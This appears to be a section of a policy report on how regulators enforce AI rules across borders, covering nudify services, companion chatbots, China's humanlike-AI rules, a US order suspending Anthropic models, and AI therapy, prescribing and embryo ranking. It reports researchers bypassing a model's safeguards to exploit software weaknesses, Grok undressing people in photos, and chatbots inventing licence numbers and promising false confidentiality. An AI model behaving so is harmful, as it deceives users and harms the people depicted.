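In late June, eSafety announced in *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts* that a service with 50,000 visits a month, and two associated services, had closed to Australians after such a direction. eSafety doesn't name the companies, but its register, *Enforcement actions and outcomes*, lists only one such direction in May, so the company that received it was almost certainly the Argentine provider. People in Australia can still open the home pages, but the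 content is blurred and they can't log in.

eSafety also announced that the seven most widely used nudify services in Australia had now either withdrawn or taken steps to comply. The seven appear to be the three from the UK-based company, the three that closed in June, and one that had only promised to comply within three weeks.

The codes protect children from seeing or making sexual material, so a service can comply by checking ages and still let an adult upload a colleague's photograph and generate a nude image of her. The three services that came back under a new owner could therefore continue to harm adult women, their most common targets.

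### From a letter to a search ban

eSafety can increase the pressure on a provider in stages:

1. It contacts the company and asks it to comply.
2. It issues a formal direction with a deadline.
3. If the company misses the deadline, eSafety can seek a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million in court.
4. It can also send notices requiring search engines to stop listing the service.

The maximum penalty had risen to A$54.6 million by July 2026, according to AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner takes Telegram to court over pro-terror material* (2026). App stores and search engines also have duties under the codes, and in June eSafety was examining whether they were meeting those duties in relation to nudify apps.

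None of the nudify cases seems to have reached a court. The only case the register describes as before a court is against the messaging service Telegram, over terrorist material. The threat of a penalty may have persuaded the company to leave, but a company in Argentina with no Australian assets could probably have ignored a fine, as most of the sites that Ofcom fined have done. Search delisting is a more credible threat because Google has a large business in Australia and can't ignore the regulator. The company may also have earned too little in Australia to make contesting the case worthwhile. The public record doesn't show why it left.

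The Digital Duty of Care bill, which Parliament passed on 25 November 2026 (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*), gives eSafety more direct powers. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports that eSafety can now order the removal or blocking of a service whose design or use is "predominantly" for making fake nudes. An age check should no longer be enough to keep such a service open. The word "predominantly" probably excludes general image generators, which the EU's new ban can cover.

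The act's wider duty to keep users safe starts in a year and replaces the existing codes, according to Reuters' *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026). Penalties will rise to as much as 5% of a company's global revenue. That should worry large platforms, but it won't make fines easier to collect from small companies abroad. The blocking power matters more for nudify sites because it doesn't depend on the provider's cooperation.

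### What visit counts miss

eSafety measures the popularity of these services in visits from Australia. A visit is neither a person nor an image. One user may visit 20 times, and another may look at the home page and leave. Since the home pages of the services that closed in June still load, some visits could continue even though nobody can log in. Someone who gets around the block with a VPN would appear to be visiting from another country.

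The figures also predate the services' withdrawal. eSafety hasn't published how many Australians moved to other services, but it reported that traffic to the Argentine service rose sharply in the six months to March 2026, a period that includes the UK-based company's withdrawal. Some users had probably switched. If all of the Argentine service's nearly 40,000 monthly visits came from them, those visits would equal about two-fifths of the 100,000 that the first three services lost. But eSafety didn't give a starting figure for the Argentine service, and its traffic might have grown without the withdrawal. Other services may also have gained users.

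eSafety withholds the services' names to avoid advertising them. That is a sensible precaution, but it means outside researchers can't easily check how well the regulator has succeeded.

Visits from Australia show where users are, but the people in the images may be elsewhere. Although a geoblock doesn't stop a stranger in London from using a Melbourne woman's photograph, it does protect her from classmates or colleagues, who may be more likely to target her and better able to show the image to people she knows. To find out whether the withdrawals helped, eSafety could compare schools' reports of fake nude images before and after each withdrawal.

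### Chatbots and the March deadline

The same codes apply to chatbots, where early compliance was much weaker. A week before the March deadline, Reuters reviewed the 50 most popular text-based AI products. It sent them prompts asking for restricted content, read their published policies and asked the companies about their plans. Reuters' *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* reports these results:

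| Public sign of compliance | Products |
|---|---|
| Age checks introduced or announced | 9 |
| Filters for all users, or plans to block Australia | 11 |
| No apparent steps | 30 |

Companion chatbots did worse than the others. Three-quarters had no working or planned filter or age check, and one-sixth didn't publish the email address the code required for reporting breaches. eSafety may therefore have the same difficulty as Ofcom in finding a company to send an order to.

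The review weights each product equally, so it probably understates how many users had some protection. Most large assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, had begun to introduce age checks or filters, and they have far more users than most companion apps. But a count of users could hide the few heaviest users, as with Dutch gambling. Some companies may also have been preparing to comply without telling anyone.

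A later check covers only four companion services. eSafety had sent them formal questions in October 2025, when none had meaningful age checks. According to eSafety, all four have since changed or promised to change something:

- Character.AI introduced age checks for Australians and removed chat for users under 18.
- Chub AI geoblocked Australia.
- Chai ended free chat with companions and now requires a subscription.
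- Nomi promised further age checks.

The regulator had singled out these companies, so their responses don't show what the 30 products without visible safeguards did. Two of the changes are also weak, because a teenager may be able to pay for Chai with a parent's card and Nomi's promise doesn't block access.

According to the report, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi also did not direct users to crisis support when they detected signs of self-harm in a conversation. A teenager who lost access to Character.AI and moved to one of these services could face a relative harm, k, well above 1. The codes now require companion chatbots to provide crisis information, but a non-complying provider is unlikely to have added it.

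eSafety surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 and found that 8% had used an AI companion, which it estimates to be about 200,000 children nationally. Many more had used a general AI assistant. For most children who lose a companion, the easiest substitute is therefore probably an assistant they already know, and they don't need to look for a foreign service.

### European orders and fines

European regulators have ordered several foreign AI companies to stop or change their practices, with mixed results. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority issued an emergency order telling Luka, the San Francisco company behind the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italians' data. The authority was concerned about risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people, and the app had no effective age check. Luka changed the app in response and introduced age checks, but in April 2025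 the authority fined it €5 million and found that the checks were still inadequate.

In January 2025, the same authority ordered the companies behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The companies had told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but the website remained reachable, and anyone could download DeepSeek's published models from other sites.

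A few months later, Italy's competition authority opened a separate case about whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false. The case ended with DeepSeek committing to improve its warnings. DeepSeek was therefore willing to negotiate with an Italian regulator, even though it had denied operating in Italy. The two authorities were asking for very different things, since a clearer warning is a much smaller concession than giving up users' data.

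Clearview AI, a New York company, is the clearest example of a company that refused to cooperate. It collected billions of photographs from the internet to build a facial-recognition database, which it sells mainly to police forces. Between 2022 and 2024, authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands imposed fines and late penalties totaling about €96 million. Clearview argued that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the Dutch fine was unenforceable. In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview, saying the company was ignoring the EU's fines.

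Britain also fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine because the company served only foreign law enforcement agencies, but a higher tribunal ruled in October 2025 that British data protection law did apply. More than three years after the fine, the dispute was still about jurisdiction, and the regulator had yet to face the problem of collecting the money.

Regulators had more success with organizations they could reach. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police for using Clearview, and did not need the company's cooperation to do so. In the United States, where Clearview has its assets, people sued the company under an Illinois law on biometric data. In 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave them a 23% stake in Clearview, worth about $52 million at the time.

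Ofcom issued its first fine against a nudify service in November 2025. It fined Itai Tech, the British-registered company behind Undress.cc, £50,000 for having no age checks and £5,000 for failing to answer a request for information. After Ofcom began its investigation, the company had blocked British visitors from the site instead of adding age checks, a withdrawal like the one in Australia.

In January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into X after people used its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. Within days, X announced that it would stop the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing. It also promised to geoblock users from generating such images where the law forbids them. X has staff and advertisers in Britain and was under pressure from many governments, so Ofcom's investigation was not the only reason for these changes. Reporters could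 still get some sexualised images from Grok weeks later.

| Provider and regulator | Assets in the home jurisdiction | Order or action | Response | What stayed reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK-based nudify company, Australia | None known | Formal warning | Blocked Australia; services returned under a new owner | Services with age checks |
| Argentina-based nudify company, Australia | None known | Direction to check ages | Almost certainly blocked Australia | Home pages |
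| Luka (Replika), Italy | None known | Order to stop processing data; €5 million fine | Added age checks | App, with checks judged inadequate in 2025 |
| DeepSeek, Italy | None, by its own account | Order to stop processing data | Denied that EU law applied; app left the stores | Website and downloadable models |
| Clearview AI, four EU countries | None, by its own account | Fines and orders to delete data | Refused to comply | Database, for customers elsewhere |
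| Itai Tech (Undress.cc), Britain | British-registered company | £55,000 in fines | Blocked Britain | Site for visitors from elsewhere |
| X (Grok), Britain | Staff and advertising business | Investigation | Restricted image editing | Chatbot, with some sexualised images |

Local assets explain only part of this pattern. Neither Clearview nor the Argentine nudify company had known assets in the country that acted against it, but Clearview refused to comply and the nudify company left. What each company wanted from the country may matter more. A nudify service wants customers, whom it reaches through search engines and payment firms that a regulator can influence. Clearview mainly wanted Europeans' photographs, which it could collect without a European app store, bank or customer. Most restricted AI services also want local customers, so regulators probably have more influence over them than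 they had over Clearview.

### China's rules on humanlike AI

China regulates companion chatbots more broadly. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) includes a translation of the rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to AI that imitates a person and offers the Chinese public continuous emotional interaction, such as care or companionship. They exclude customer service, education and work assistants that don't involve this kind of interaction.

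Providers may not offer minors "virtual relatives or virtual companions". They need a parent's or guardian's consent to offer other humanlike services to children under 14. They must also try to identify minors, and they must remind any user who has been chatting for two hours how long the session has lasted. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its security assessment, and must refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

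The ban for minors is stricter than the government's first proposal. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, describe a draft that would have let minors use companions with a guardian's permission. But the government dropped some of the draft's other requirements, including one that a human take over a conversation when a user clearly raised self-harm.

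It is still hard to decide when an ordinary chatbot becomes a companion. Singer and Sheehan report that Hong Yanqing, a Chinese legal scholar who helps to draft technical standards, proposed three signs: the AI actively recognises the user's emotions, it adjusts its replies accordingly, and it uses a structured empathetic style. Any two would bring the conversation under the rules. This test could cover a general chatbot that a teenager treats as a partner, whereas Illinois's therapy law mostly fails to cover chatbots that people treat as therapists. But to apply Hong's test, a company would have to monitor private conversations closely.

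Chinese companies responded before the rules took effect. PYMNTS's *Human-Like AI Services Face Greater Restrictions in China* cites a Bloomberg report that ByteDance's Doubao, the country's most popular chatbot, would shut down its custom AI persona feature on 15 July. Alibaba's Qwen and other large platforms were taking similar steps. These changes seem to go further than the ban, which covers only minors. A company that isn't sure which users are under 18 may find it safer to close a feature to everyone, and adults then lose a service that the law still allows.

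There is no evidence yet that these users moved to foreign companions. The Bloomberg report covers only what companies did. Switching to a foreign app would be harder in China than in most countries, because China blocks Character.AI and only a small percentage of people there seem to use VPNs. Users could more easily try a smaller Chinese app or ask a general chatbot to play the lost character. Some may be attached enough to a persona to make more effort, but a foreign app couldn't give them the same one. Researchers could look for such a shift by comparing Chinese-language use of foreign companion apps before and after 15 July, although VPNs would hide many of those users' locations.

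China and American states also differ in who enforces the rules. Singer and Sheehan note that California's law on companion chatbots relies partly on users suing for damages, whereas China relies on a central regulator and detailed technical requirements. China can easily enforce its rules against ByteDance and Alibaba, and it can block foreign sites that ignore them. California has no firewall to block foreign sites, but many of the companies it wants to regulate are headquartered there.

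### When the supplier's government cuts off access

A provider's government can restrict users abroad far more quickly than those users' home regulators can. In June 2026, for example, the US ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect immediately. Anthropic said the order covered even its own foreign employees.

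Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not apply the order selectively because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Geoblocking would have cut off an American in Paris and let in a French student in Boston. Checking every customer's passport would have missed the many people who use a model through their employer's software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that companies might also have to control access through internal tools and automated systems.

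A VPN couldn't help foreign users get around the order, because they couldn't reach the models from any country. Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors remained available as substitutes.

How much those substitutes mattered depends on what the government was trying to prevent. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find weaknesses in software. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic tested other models and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses. On that evidence, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from them. But Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and the test doesn't apply to everything Mythos 5 can do. The company describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding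 and exploiting software weaknesses.

The two sides settled the matter within three weeks. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the conditions in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. People outside the United States regained access to the model on terms their own governments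 had no part in setting. Some European lawmakers called the power to reimpose controls a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI.

The episode also shows how much a home regulator would gain if the provider's government helped. Anthropic complied on the day the order arrived, while eSafety needed more than three months after the codes took effect to get one small nudify company to block Australians. But the US government acted on its own security concerns. It has shown little interest in enforcing other countries' online safety rules against American companies, and some members of Congress want to protect those companies from foreign regulators altogether.

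## Early cases in health care: AI therapy, AI prescribing and embryo prediction

Health regulators work mostly through licences, which determine who may practise as a therapist, which pharmacies may dispense medicines and which clinics may create embryos. AI can now do part of each of these jobs from another state or country. Three recent cases give a first indication of where licensing still works.

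### What Illinois and Nevada forbid

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* requires an Illinois licence to provide therapy, so a therapist licensed only in Indiana doesn't qualify. The Act defines therapy as any service that aims to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling and billing, or to prepare notes from a recorded session if the client agrees in writing. They may not let it counsel clients, detect emotions or make therapeutic decisions on its own.

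Illinois's licensing department can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing. Its order has the force of a court judgment, so the state can collect from assets in Illinois without suing first. The usual limits on enforcing penal fines apply outside Illinois.

Nevada's law took effect in July 2025. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars AI companies from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental health care, or programming the systems to claim this. The ban covers any "feature, avatar or embodiment" presented as a therapist. Companies also may not offer people in Nevada a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000. The law also bars public schools from replacing counsellors with AI and clinicians from using AI to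 treat patients directly.

Other states have since chosen between these approaches. A guide on an app maker's website, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), compares their penalties.

| State | In force | Main rule | Penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI; no sale of users' health information | Up to $2,500 |
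| Nevada | July 2025 | No posing as a therapist; no systems designed to give professional care | Up to $15,000 |
| Illinois | August 2025 | No therapy without a licensed professional | Up to $10,000 |
| Tennessee | July 2026 | No advertising of AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 |

Rhode Island copied the Illinois law almost word for word in June 2026. Ruder counts Tennessee as one of seven states that ban AI therapy chatbots, but Tennessee's law covers only what companies say about their products. Unlike the Illinois and Nevada laws, it lets individuals sue.

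California nearly joined them. The legislature passed a bill on AI therapy by 40 votes to 0 and 74 to 1, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). The bill's author had argued that AI could be a professional's tool but "cannot be the professional itself", according to Senator Padilla's office. Many AI companies have their headquarters and assets in California, so a ban there would have been easier to enforce than one in Illinois.

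### Ash left and Earkick changed its wording

Unlike Ash, Earkick stayed in Illinois and changed only how it described its chatbot. Shastri reports that the company at first avoided the word "therapist". Earkick adopted the word after users put it in their reviews, because it helped people find the app in searches, and dropped it in September 2025.

The new wording doesn't change the chatbot people use, but it may help Earkick in Illinois, where the law exempts self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy". A regulator could reply that a chatbot that answers a distressed person isn't "materials", or that a "chatbot for self care" still aims to improve mental health. The wording should help less in Nevada, because the second ban there depends on what the company designed the system to do.

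The Illinois licensing department announced that it could investigate any suspected violation (IDFPR, 2025), but it isn't known to have fined anyone under the act. In IGPA's *Q&A with Sara Gerke*, Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, doubts that a maximum fine of $10,000 per violation will deter companies, although she took the early withdrawals as a sign that the law was having an effect. The act doesn't define what counts as a violation. If each user counted separately, a company with 1,000 users in Illinois could owe $10 million.

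States have so far taken their most visible action under older laws. In 2025, the Consumer Federation of America complained to every state's attorney general about therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. It alleged that these chatbots gave invented licence numbers and falsely promised confidentiality. Pennsylvania later sued Character.AI over its psychiatrist characters (Ruttenberg, 2026, *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License*).

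### State borders or product categories?

People in Illinois can disguise their location to reach Ash or switch to a general chatbot. There seems to be no public data comparing the use of Ash, Earkick or general chatbots in Illinois before and after the law, so the number of people who do either is unknown.

More people almost certainly use general chatbots for support than reach a withdrawn therapy app from across the border. The number who reach a withdrawn app can't exceed the number who want one, whereas chatbot users can include those same people as well as everyone who only ever used a general chatbot for support. Rinehart (2025), in *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*, also asks how the state will treat meditation apps and mood-tracking journals.

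Supporters of the Illinois law can answer that it protects the meaning of a licence and was never meant to stop people confiding in a machine. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada laws on behalf of social workers, told Axios that the state would quickly shut down someone who opened a corner shop and claimed to be a clinical social worker. On this view, people who confide in ChatGPT haven't been promised professional care, just as they haven't when they confide in a friend or turn to a book. Mario Treto, who heads the Illinois licensing department, also says that therapy requires clinical judgment and ethical responsibility that AI can't yet replicate.

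This defence is strong when a chatbot invents a licence number, but weaker when a therapy app like Ash tells users that it doesn't replace a therapist. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the research on Therabot, objects that Illinois gives developers no clear way to prove that an app is safe and effective. Rinehart points out that the governor's statement on signing the law listed protecting therapists' jobs as one of the law's purposes. The safety concern may still be valid, but a law meant only to protect patients would probably have allowed apps that had been shown to be safe and effective.

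The category gap may narrow. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults. The New York law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lists a dozen features that companion chatbots may not use with minors, and a chatbot that violates it could be shut down. If such measures made general chatbots refuse therapy-like conversations in some states, people there would have more reason to seek services across the border.

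### Utah's AI prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah announced the first state-approved programme that lets AI take part in renewing prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Doctronic, a New York start-up, runs the system. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular rules for a company while the office monitors for harm, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox.

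Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* describe how a request works:

1. The patient confirms that they are in Utah and submits selfies and a photo ID.
2. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription.
3. A chatbot asks about symptoms, other medicines and changes in the patient's medical history.
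4. If nothing looks wrong, the AI renews the prescription and sends it to a local pharmacy. Otherwise, it passes the patient to a doctor.

About 190 common medicines are eligible. The list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine blood tests. In the first phase, a doctor must approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. This was still the case in July 2026, though Doctronic expected to move to fully automatic renewals soon.

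Members of Utah's medical licensing board learned of the programme from the news. Eleven of them wrote to the state in spring 2026, asking it to halt the programme. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, said that a patient's condition has often changed after six months. He gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The state refused because doctors were still reviewing every refill, according to The Next Web's *Utah let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor*.

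The state nevertheless accepted some of the criticism. In a May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) acknowledged that the database shows which drugs a patient has collected but does not reliably show their test results or new diagnoses. It also conceded that this information matters most in chronic illness, which is what the programme covers. But about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and strictly requiring full medical records could exclude many of them. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records and ask those who decline for a reason.

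The memo also proposed that patients on blood thinners see a doctor regularly and that flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, be removed from the list. By July, a heart-rhythm drug had come off the list. The office also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause from its terms of service saying that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". A state that licenses a service can require such changes before the service opens, but not from a foreign provider that its residents find for themselves.

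### What the results show so far

About three months into the programme, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Reported disagreements between the AI and a supervising clinician carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

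Because a doctor approves every request, the absence of incidents is weak evidence of how safe the AI would be alone. Doctronic's own data are more relevant. The AI agreed with doctors in more than 99% of cases, though nobody outside the company has reported checking that figure. Even a 1% disagreement rate would mean 1,000 disputed renewals in every 100,000. Doctronic's only published study concerned diagnosis, and the AI's answers matched doctors' in 80% of 500 consultations.

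Utah has expanded its experiment anyway. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports three new programmes, one each for initial acne prescriptions, refills and pelvic floor therapy plans. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined.

### Why a pharmacy makes the border easier to hold

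Doctronic's location check looks weak because someone in Idaho could claim to be in Utah, but a pharmacist must still fill the renewal. Idaho could therefore tell its own pharmacies to reject AI renewals instead of pursuing Doctronic. Pharmacies are easier to regulate because they have premises, stock and a licence to lose. A determined patient could collect the pills in Utah, but would have to keep returning because renewals last only 30 to 90 days.

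Patients also have less reason to cross a border for a renewal than for an AI therapist. A renewal requires an existing prescription, so most of these patients have a doctor they can ask. According to the Utah office's memo, most states also let pharmacists give an emergency refill when they can't reach the prescriber. In terms of the earlier model, the best lawful alternative to an AI renewal, A, is worth nearly as much as the restricted service, B.

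*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health's AI may prescribe acne treatments from $4.99 a month, with three stages of physician review. Someone in another state who has no prescription and faces a long wait for a dermatologist would gain more from this service than from a refill.

A state can't stop medicine from crossing its border just because medicine is a physical product, as the mailing of abortion pills into states with bans has shown. The restricting state needs authority over the pharmacy that dispenses the medicine, or help from the state that has that authority.

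It is also unclear whether a pharmacy outside Utah may fill an AI renewal. *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, an analysis by the law firm Quarles, says most state laws assume a licensed human wrote the prescription. Pharmacists have their own duty to judge whether a prescription is proper, and the firm asks how that duty applies when software made the decision and whether pharmacies will be able to tell that AI was involved. As long as doctors approve every renewal, a pharmacist outside Utah may see only a doctor's name and have no reason to object. The question will be harder to avoid if Doctronic stops using doctors to approve each request.

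The Food and Drug Administration has authorised no AI chatbots and has indicated that it will take a hands-off approach. A bill in Congress would let AI prescribe approved medicines, but only where state law allows it, so the rules would still differ between states.

### British embryos and an American ranking

In fertility treatment, the physical step also takes place in the home jurisdiction, but Britain is struggling to use it to enforce its rules. British clinics may test embryos for serious inherited conditions and for missing or extra chromosomes, but they may not rank embryos by polygenic scores, which combine many small genetic effects to estimate a person's disease risk, height or IQ.

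Some patients get the scores anyway. Progress Educational Trust's *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P* explains that the newest chromosome tests often read the embryo's genome. Patients ask for the raw data, send it to an American company, and then ask their clinic to transfer a particular embryo. They don't have to tell the clinic why they prefer it.

The Guardian's *UK IVF couples use legal loophole to rank embryos* reported in December 2025 that Herasight, an American company, had worked with couples at British clinics. The company charges $50,000 for any number of embryos. Cristina Hickman, an embryologist who founded the Avenues clinic in London, knew of two patients there who were using or planning to use the service. One of them, who had 16 embryos, wanted to reduce the risk of diabetes and choose embryos with a high predicted IQ. She said the service cost less per year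 than private school.

### The regulator's position and the dispute over data

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) regulates British fertility clinics. In *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence*, its chief executive, Peter Thompson, argues that polygenic testing of embryos serves none of the purposes that the law permits. Testing for a disease is allowed only when there is a particular risk of a serious condition, for example because the parents carry it. He adds that clinics can't avoid the ban by having the analysis done abroad, and that a clinician who acts on a preference based on the test's scores breaks the law. The NHS Genomics Education Programme reports that a clinic offering the test could lose its licence and face criminal charges.

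Thompson told the Guardian that nothing stops a British couple from seeking the test, or even treatment, overseas. When a member of the House of Lords asked how the government would keep foreign scores out of British clinics, health minister Merron (2025) restated the law in a written answer, *Genetics*, but named no new measure.

The two sides also disagree about whether patients are entitled to the data. In Progress Educational Trust's *Why I think PGT-P should be legalised in the UK*, Hickman argues that data protection law gives patients a right to the raw file and that a laboratory would break the law by refusing to provide it. Thompson replies that data which can't lawfully guide treatment in Britain isn't the patient's personal data, so patients have no automatic right to it. If Thompson is right, laboratories could close the route by refusing requests, but his argument wouldn't require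 them to, so a willing laboratory could apparently still hand over the file.

Hickman also considers the ban unenforceable. Clinics' consent forms routinely ask patients which embryo they prefer, but not why, and she doubts that a judge would make a patient accept a different one. The HFEA can punish a clinic that knowingly uses the scores, but a patient can get around the rule by not mentioning them. Clinicians then can't explain the results or correct a misunderstanding, which is Hickman's main argument for legalisation. She would restrict testing to health and opposes selection for intelligence or appearance.

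### What the company promises and what scientists doubt

Herasight claims that a couple with five embryos can gain six IQ points on average. The estimates below assume that embryos' predicted scores follow a bell curve, that the gain is relative to choosing at random, and that scores are unrelated to which embryos survive. The best of five then averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of six points implies a standard deviation of about 5.2 points. The second-best embryo averages only 0.5 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 2.6 points, and the third offers no gain on average. Many transfers fail, so some couples who pay to select the best embryo will have a child from the second or third. With 16 embryos, the expected gain from the best one rises to about nine points.

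These figures assume that the scores are as accurate as the company believes, which many specialists doubt. In January 2026, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that clinics should not use the technology outside research, and that it could mislead patients about what the scores can reliably predict. Julia Chain, the HFEA's chair, said in *HFEA Chair Julia Chain on what genomics mean for fertility treatment* that the scores are more informative about populations than about individuals. The regulator's scientific advisers also worry that patients will discard healthy embryos over a small predicted risk and reduce their chance of having a baby. That danger is smaller if patients use the scores only to decide which embryo to try first and keep the rest in reserve.

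Defenders reply that doctors routinely use uncertain predictions, for instance to estimate the risk of heart disease. Progress Educational Trust's *PGT-P in the UK* argues that the scores have improved considerably since Parliament last considered the law. Better scores would address the complaint about accuracy, but not the objection that wealthy parents could buy advantages for their children.

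### Is this AI, and why does only the data travel?

A polygenic score is a statistical prediction of a trait, based here on an embryo's DNA. Researchers use large genetic databases, such as UK Biobank, to estimate how strongly each genetic variant is linked to the trait. For a basic score, a computer multiplies each estimate by the number of copies of the variant the embryo carries, from zero to two, and adds up the results. Companies may use more complex methods to choose the weight given to each variant. Even a basic score would arguably count as AI under a broad legal definition such as Nevada's, which includes machine-based systems that infer predictions from data. British law restricts the purpose of the test, whether or not the software counts as AI.

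The embryos can stay frozen in London because a laboratory has already taken the cells and read the DNA, and the American company needs only the resulting file. The company sends back a list that the patient can remember or write down.

The clinic is a much weaker checkpoint than a pharmacy because an embryologist can transfer an embryo without ever seeing the ranking of embryos. A pharmacist can't dispense a restricted medicine without a prescription, which the regulator can inspect. Pharmacies could become weaker checkpoints too if their records don't show when AI made the prescribing decision.

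### Too few cases to estimate demand

All three cases became public partly because someone wanted them to. Ash asked its users to lobby legislators, Hickman is campaigning to change the law, and Utah hopes other states will follow its example. The evidence therefore leaves out people who quietly use a restricted service and providers that avoid attention. The cases can show that a route exists and whom a regulator could act against along it, but not how many people use it or whether they come to more harm than they would have at home.

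Regulators could easily collect some of the missing numbers. Illinois could ask the maker of Ash how many people the app turns away each month, and the HFEA could ask laboratories how many patients request their embryos' raw data. Utah could publish how many people fail Doctronic's location check, although that count would miss people who passed by lying about where they were.
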